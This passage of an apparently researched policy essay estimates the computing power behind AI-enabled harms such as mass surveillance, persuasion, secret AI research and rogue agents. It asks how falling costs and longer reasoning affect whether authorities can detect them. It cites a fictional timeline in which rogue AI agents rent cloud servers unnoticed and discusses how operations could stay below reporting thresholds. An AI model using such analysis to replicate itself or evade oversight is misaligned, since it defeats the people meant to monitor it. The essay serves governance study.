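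A careful project would test its ideas on smaller models first. If it ran a hundred experiments in a year, each of 10^23 operations, they would keep 185 servers busy. The agents would need another 97, bringing the total to 282 servers, or about 2,300 accelerators drawing 2.8 megawatts. The rent would be $39.5 million, close to the $41 million that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives for training GPT-4. An authority could notice a newcomer of that size, but might take it for an ordinary AI company because it would resemble one in most respects.

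The project would become much more conspicuous if it had to test its best ideas at full scale, since a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 15,000 H100s for a year. It is uncertain how many such runs it would need. A secret project could put off the large run until the end if results from small models reliably carried over to large ones, but it would need many large runs if they often didn't. Better agents might waste fewer experiments, but they would also think of more experiments worth running.

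According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects that once models can fully improve themselves, the pace of progress will depend almost entirely on available computing power. On that view, a hidden project with 2,300 accelerators would progress far more slowly than the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, over a thousand times what the project would have. The project would be dangerous mainly if it found something the companies had missed, or was willing to do something they would not.

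The work would be much easier to hide inside one of those companies. The owner of a cluster like Colossus could give 2,300 chips to a secret project and lose just over 1 percent of the cluster's capacity. A regulator who knew how many chips the company had would still need its internal records, or an employee willing to talk, to learn what those 2,300 were used for.

### Who could act on what they saw

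Large installations have few owners, which ought to make them easier to govern. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and January 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies had been gaining share from governments and universities, and that about three-quarters of the computing power in its data set was in the United States. Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power the main developers use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does for five of them, partly from financial filings and what the companies disclose about their power supply.

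Knowing who owns the chips is of limited use if the owner is the government. A domestic regulator has the strongest inspection powers, since it can demand accounts and electricity records and send people into the building, and it can use those powers against a company that breaks the law. But the most likely operator of a system that reads a whole country's messages is that country's own security service, which may be exempt from the regulator's rules and can have the exemption widened. If a private company runs the cameras for the police, the regulator may find nothing illegal. Legislators can also loosen the rules. For example, Quartz describes a European Commission draft that would let AI companies process specially protected kinds of personal data.

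Developers of closed models can sometimes refuse to let governments use them for mass surveillance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, among other things, and the government refused any restrictions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, which *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes on the danger of mass surveillance. A government running an open-weight model on its own servers would not need the developer's permission.

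A foreign government has different interests and weaker tools. It could probably find a video surveillance system that used several gigawatts, and could block sales of chips for it. It would struggle to distinguish a thousand servers that read private messages from a thousand that translate documents. The American rule on remote access would apply if a Chinese company rented those servers from a data centre abroad, but not if the Chinese state used its own. Even if the foreign government could prove what the servers were for, it could do little beyond imposing sanctions and publicizing the surveillance, and it might be running a similar system at home.

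*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a body can enforce only what its members have agreed to prohibit. States seem most likely to agree to prohibit rogue agents, because these threaten every government, although states that use such agents for cyberwarfare would want exceptions. States would have good reasons to want a limit on secret AI research but equally good reasons to cheat, because the state that won the race might gain a large military advantage. They are least likely to agree to limit surveillance of their own citizens.

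Cloud companies may have reasons not to report AI agents that rent their machines. In an invented episode in *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a provider realises that its strange customers are AI agents and expects the authorities to confiscate its machines without compensation if it reports them. Instead, the provider or one of its employees copies the model and sells it. The incentive is plausible, and a law could weaken it by paying providers for machines they lose after making a report. Providers whose machines the agents have hijacked don't need this payment as a reason to report, because they are already losing rent.

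The most practical limits on surveillance may be laws rather than controls on chips. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) proposes bans on facial recognition and limits on tracking people and on how long anyone may keep the data. A court could apply such a law to a system of any size, including one that runs on fourteen servers or inside the cameras. But the law would work only where the government obeys the courts, and in the countries with the most extensive surveillance it often doesn't.

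## How cheaper models and longer reasoning change the answer

The estimates so far describe the models and chips of 2025 and 2026, and they will soon be out of date. Models are coming to need less computing power to run, which makes harms harder to detect. An operation that needs two hundred servers today may soon need fewer than fifty, roughly the lowest reporting threshold in force. But a model often does better when its user lets it work on a task for longer, and the extra computing this takes can make some harms easier to detect.

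### How quickly costs are falling

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

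Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that decline at roughly 725-fold, far more than the 47-fold drop expected over 18 months at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of a given score. According to Roodman and Bye, that cost has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing. If they are comparing compound rates, cheaper computing cut the cost of a score by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and better models, better software and changes in what sellers charge cut it by a further factor of more than eight.

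The delay before a home computer can match the best models is a more direct measure for self-hosting. In August 2025, Epoch AI put this delay at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming GPU, and its *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes no newer measurement. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that fits on a gaming GPU, scored 74 percent the following July.

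*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on an index of many tests rose from 10 to 47, and the laptop's owner got this improvement without buying new hardware. The later model had to be heavily compressed to fit, and its higher score doesn't mean it is 4.7 times as intelligent as the earlier one.

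Test scores probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared the two on 17 tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, which developers cannot tune their models to pass.

### Old abilities spread while new ones appear

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs do not simply let everyone catch up. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

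A given AI ability costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more ability each year, so those with the largest budgets reach abilities that nobody had before (the performance effect). A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear first at a company with a lot of computing power, then at smaller companies, and finally on hardware that an individual can afford.

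Pilz and colleagues defined the two effects for the cost of training, which an individual who downloads an open-weight model does not pay, but both effects also apply to inference. In a year, the same server will be able to run a better model than it can today, and a fraudster will be able to run today's model with less computing power.

Whether an old ability remains dangerous depends on the harm. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software for recognising handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress made little difference. Fake images may be close to that ceiling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults could identify images from generators released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, close to chance. Once a home computer can make pictures that good,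 a company with a thousand times the computing power can't make ones that are much more convincing.

When attackers and defenders compete, being ahead of the other side matters more than reaching any fixed level of capability. Defenders may have already used last year's best model to find and fix the flaws that an attacker could exploit with it. Falling costs therefore do more to spread harms such as fake images, whose victims have no comparable way to prepare, than to spread attacks on well-maintained software.

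### From two hundred servers to one or two

An operation that held daily conversations with 50 million people would need about 200 reference servers. If its computing needs fell as fast as the cost of a test score, the number would be

servers after t years = servers now ÷ 13^t

That gives about 15 servers (200 ÷ 13) after one year and one or two (200 ÷ 169) after two. With a fivefold yearly fall, the operation would need 40 servers after one year and 8 after two. The table applies three rates to the largest operations considered so far. The twofold rate is an assumption, included as a slow case.

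| Operation | Reference servers now | Years until it needs fewer than 50, if needs fall 13-fold a year | If 5-fold | If 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily conversations with 50 million people | 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Reading the messages of 300 million people | 1,078 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Running a million agents | 9,700 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Examining one frame a second from 100 million cameras | 776,000 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 13.9 |

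The 13-fold column probably overstates how fast the number of machines needed falls, because prices can fall at a different rate. Some of the savings come from models that need fewer tokens to solve a problem. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a case from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In April 2025, a model used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent. By December, a newer one needed only about 5 million. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but the cost fell only threefold because each of the newer model's tokens was more expensive.

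Savings of this kind help someone who wants a problem solved, but not a propagandist who has to write 5,000 tokens to each of 50 million people, because the conversations stay the same length however efficiently the model reasons. The propagandist would need a model that does less arithmetic per token. Such models keep appearing. Puri found that the model size needed to reach one middling test score fell about tenfold in a year, but test scores are a poor guide to how well a small model holds a long conversation.

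Prices also depend on the market. A company can cut prices to win customers without using fewer chips, and a shortage can keep prices high even as each answer takes less computing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a shortage may be hiding some efficiency gains.

The cheapest way to reach a given score may not be available to someone who self-hosts. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model that OpenAI runs for huge numbers of customers at once. A person with one or two servers has to use an open-weight model and will probably run it much less efficiently.

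Even so, every row of the table moves in the same direction. To keep up with a 13-fold change each year, an authority would have to lower a threshold of fifty servers to about four after one year and to two or three accelerators after two. The threshold would then cover many small businesses. If the authority kept it at fifty servers, it would miss more harmful operations each year.

Thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations also become looser over time, even if nobody changes them. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which these thresholds don't measure. If a data centre's chips improved in the same proportions, it could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier without exceeding the limit in the American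 rule on remote access.

### When a model works on a task for longer

Inference scaling means getting better results from the same model by letting it use more computing on each task. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and choose among them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that multiplying the computing used on a task by 10 can help as much as multiplying the amount of training by 3 to 10. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

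Ord asks what would happen if companies stopped getting much from larger training runs and instead used 100 times as much computing power per task. Anyone who stole or downloaded the weights would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the expense of using the model at scale. Having the weights would therefore matter less relative to having computing power.

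Ord first made the argument in February 2025 in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writing that rapid scaling of this kind would lower the importance of open-weight models. In the October version, he writes that it would "somewhat" lower it. The weaker wording fits what has happened since, as open-weight models have kept improving and differences between models have often mattered more than extra tokens. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack.

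The argument works well for large operations. If each of the 50 million conversations needed 100 times as many tokens, the operator would need about 20,000 servers, or 160,000 accelerators, which would rent for $7.7 million a day. Hardly anyone could afford that, and nobody could hide it in rented data centres. But the operator would spend that much only if longer reasoning made the conversations more persuasive, and there is little evidence that it would.

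#### The exception for a few tasks

Ord makes an exception for people who don't need to use a model at scale and want very good performance on a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling helps them because they can give a weaker model enough computing power to do what once required a stronger one. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference.

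The reference server can be used to test whether that much inference would be noticeable. Suppose that an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, reasoning included, and that the user gives the model 10,000 times as much computing:

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million tokens

100,000,000 ÷ 14,800 = 6,757 seconds, or just under two hours

Renting the server for that long would cost about $30. An amateur running Kimi K3 on two servers, at the speeds Lambda measured, would need about four days to generate the 100 million tokens. If the model used 100,000 times the usual computing, a factor Ord also mentions, the answer would take 19 hours on the reference server. To keep fifty reference servers busy for one day, the user would have to ask 640 questions that each take 100 million tokens, or give a single question 6.4 million times the usual computing.

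The exception therefore holds for detection. Someone who needs only a few answers can use thousands of times as much computing power on each one and still look like any other customer with one server.

The extra computing is less certain to improve the answers. Ord notes that inference scaling helps most when a solution can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of computing can overcome. Inference scaling is therefore likely to help a hacker, who can test an exploit by running it, more than a would-be poisoner.

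#### How long the extra cost lasts

The computing needed for a particular result falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, even when the first model to reach it needed a great deal of inference. In its hypothetical example, the first AI able to do a task does it for $50,000. At that rate, the task would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

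Longer reasoning and falling costs can be combined in one formula:

servers later = servers now × increase in computing per task ÷ (yearly fall)^years

If the operator of the 200 servers made the model use 100 times as much computing per conversation, and computing needs otherwise fell 13-fold a year, the operation would need 200 × 100 ÷ 13², or about 118 servers, after two years. The extra reasoning would keep the operation visible for about 1.8 years longer, or about 2.9 years longer if needs fell fivefold a year.

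Developers can also move the computation for reasoning into training. They let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, a step called distillation. Ord's example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its final version reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, well above the best human players. Without any search, its rating was 3,055, which is a professional level. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory succeed with repeated rounds of this process on language models. If one did and published the weights, users could get the benefit of that reasoning without doing the computation themselves.

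Inference is also easier to spread out than training, so Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective as more of the computing goes into inference.

### Whether attackers have to match defenders' spending

The computing an attacker needs to hack a system may depend on how much the defender has used. Breunig (2026) argued this in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview kept making progress as it received more tokens. If using more tokens always uncovers more flaws, Breunig reasoned, defenders are safe only when they use more tokens to look for flaws than attackers do. Breunig compared this to cryptocurrencies that use "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve puzzles and those that do more computing win more often.

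Breunig's figure of $12,500 per attempt has proved far too high, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Cheaper tokens help both attackers and defenders, and each can respond by buying more. Breunig expects the market value of an exploit to determine how much they spend. If a flaw is worth a million dollars to an attacker, that much money would rent fifty H100 servers for 52 days. When models become more efficient, the attacker gets more tokens for the same money but rents about the same number of servers, unless rental prices change. On this view, a hunt for valuable flaws would remain detectable while most other harms became harder to detect.

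The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, rejects the comparison with proof of work. In a cryptocurrency puzzle, every attempt has some chance of succeeding, so enough attempts will eventually work. For independent attempts with a chance p,

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 percent. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Sanfilippo argues that for many flaws a weak model's chance is zero, because it soon runs out of different ways to read the same code. Sanfilippo's example is an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises only when several errors combine. The weaker models Sanfilippo tried sometimes flagged the separate errors but did not identify how they combine.

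AISI's results partly support both. As Crosley recounts, the strongest models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while weaker ones had stopped. Extra computing power seems to help a model that is already good enough for the target. An attacker whose open-weight model is some months behind the best therefore can't always make up the difference by renting more servers, and has less reason to rent enough of them to attract attention.

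Defenders may not need to match an attacker's spending either. Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026) argues that defenders currently have the advantage, because they usually know more about their own code, logs and history, and can give all of that information to the model. Users of open-source software can also share the cost. If a thousand companies rely on the same program and each spends $1,000 checking it, an attacker is up against $1 million of checking. But Breunig points out that a widely used program is also a more valuable target, which gives attackers a reason to spend more on it.

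Publishing a security fix can make an attack cheaper because the fix reveals the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. That would rent an H100 server for about two and a half days. In such cases, defenders gain more from delivering updates quickly than from buying tokens.

An attacker can also avoid the race by choosing a victim who isn't taking part. The race is therefore most likely to raise the computing power needed to attack software that many skilled people already check.

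### Using the delay

Pilz and colleagues use "critical period" to mean the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people. Controlling large-scale computing can help an authority learn about new abilities during this period and can keep some operations too expensive for most people. It can't extend the period indefinitely, so Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and developers should use the time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues reached a similar view.

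The period is short when developers publish their models' weights, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models on Epoch AI's index. Authorities have more time with large operations, from about half a year for mass conversation to several years for analyzing footage from a whole country's cameras.

Some proposed controls, such as tamper-proof meters on chips, would arrive too late for most of these harms. Ansari reported an estimate that it would take at least five and a half years for enough chips to have the meters. By then, even if the computing needed per agent fell only fivefold each year, a million agents would fit on fewer than fifty servers. The meters might still be useful for the largest systems, but they can't be the main preparation for harms that will soon require only one machine.

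Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the strongest models should share information about new dangers with governments and use their lead to build defences. In computer security, they can search important programs for flaws before weaker models can find them.

A stronger model may be less help against a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker model had helped to design. They recommend controlling what an attacker has to obtain, through checks on laboratory equipment and on orders for synthetic DNA. Persuasion is harder to defend against, because protecting people from manipulation by AI may require monitoring their private messages, and governments could use the same systems for surveillance.
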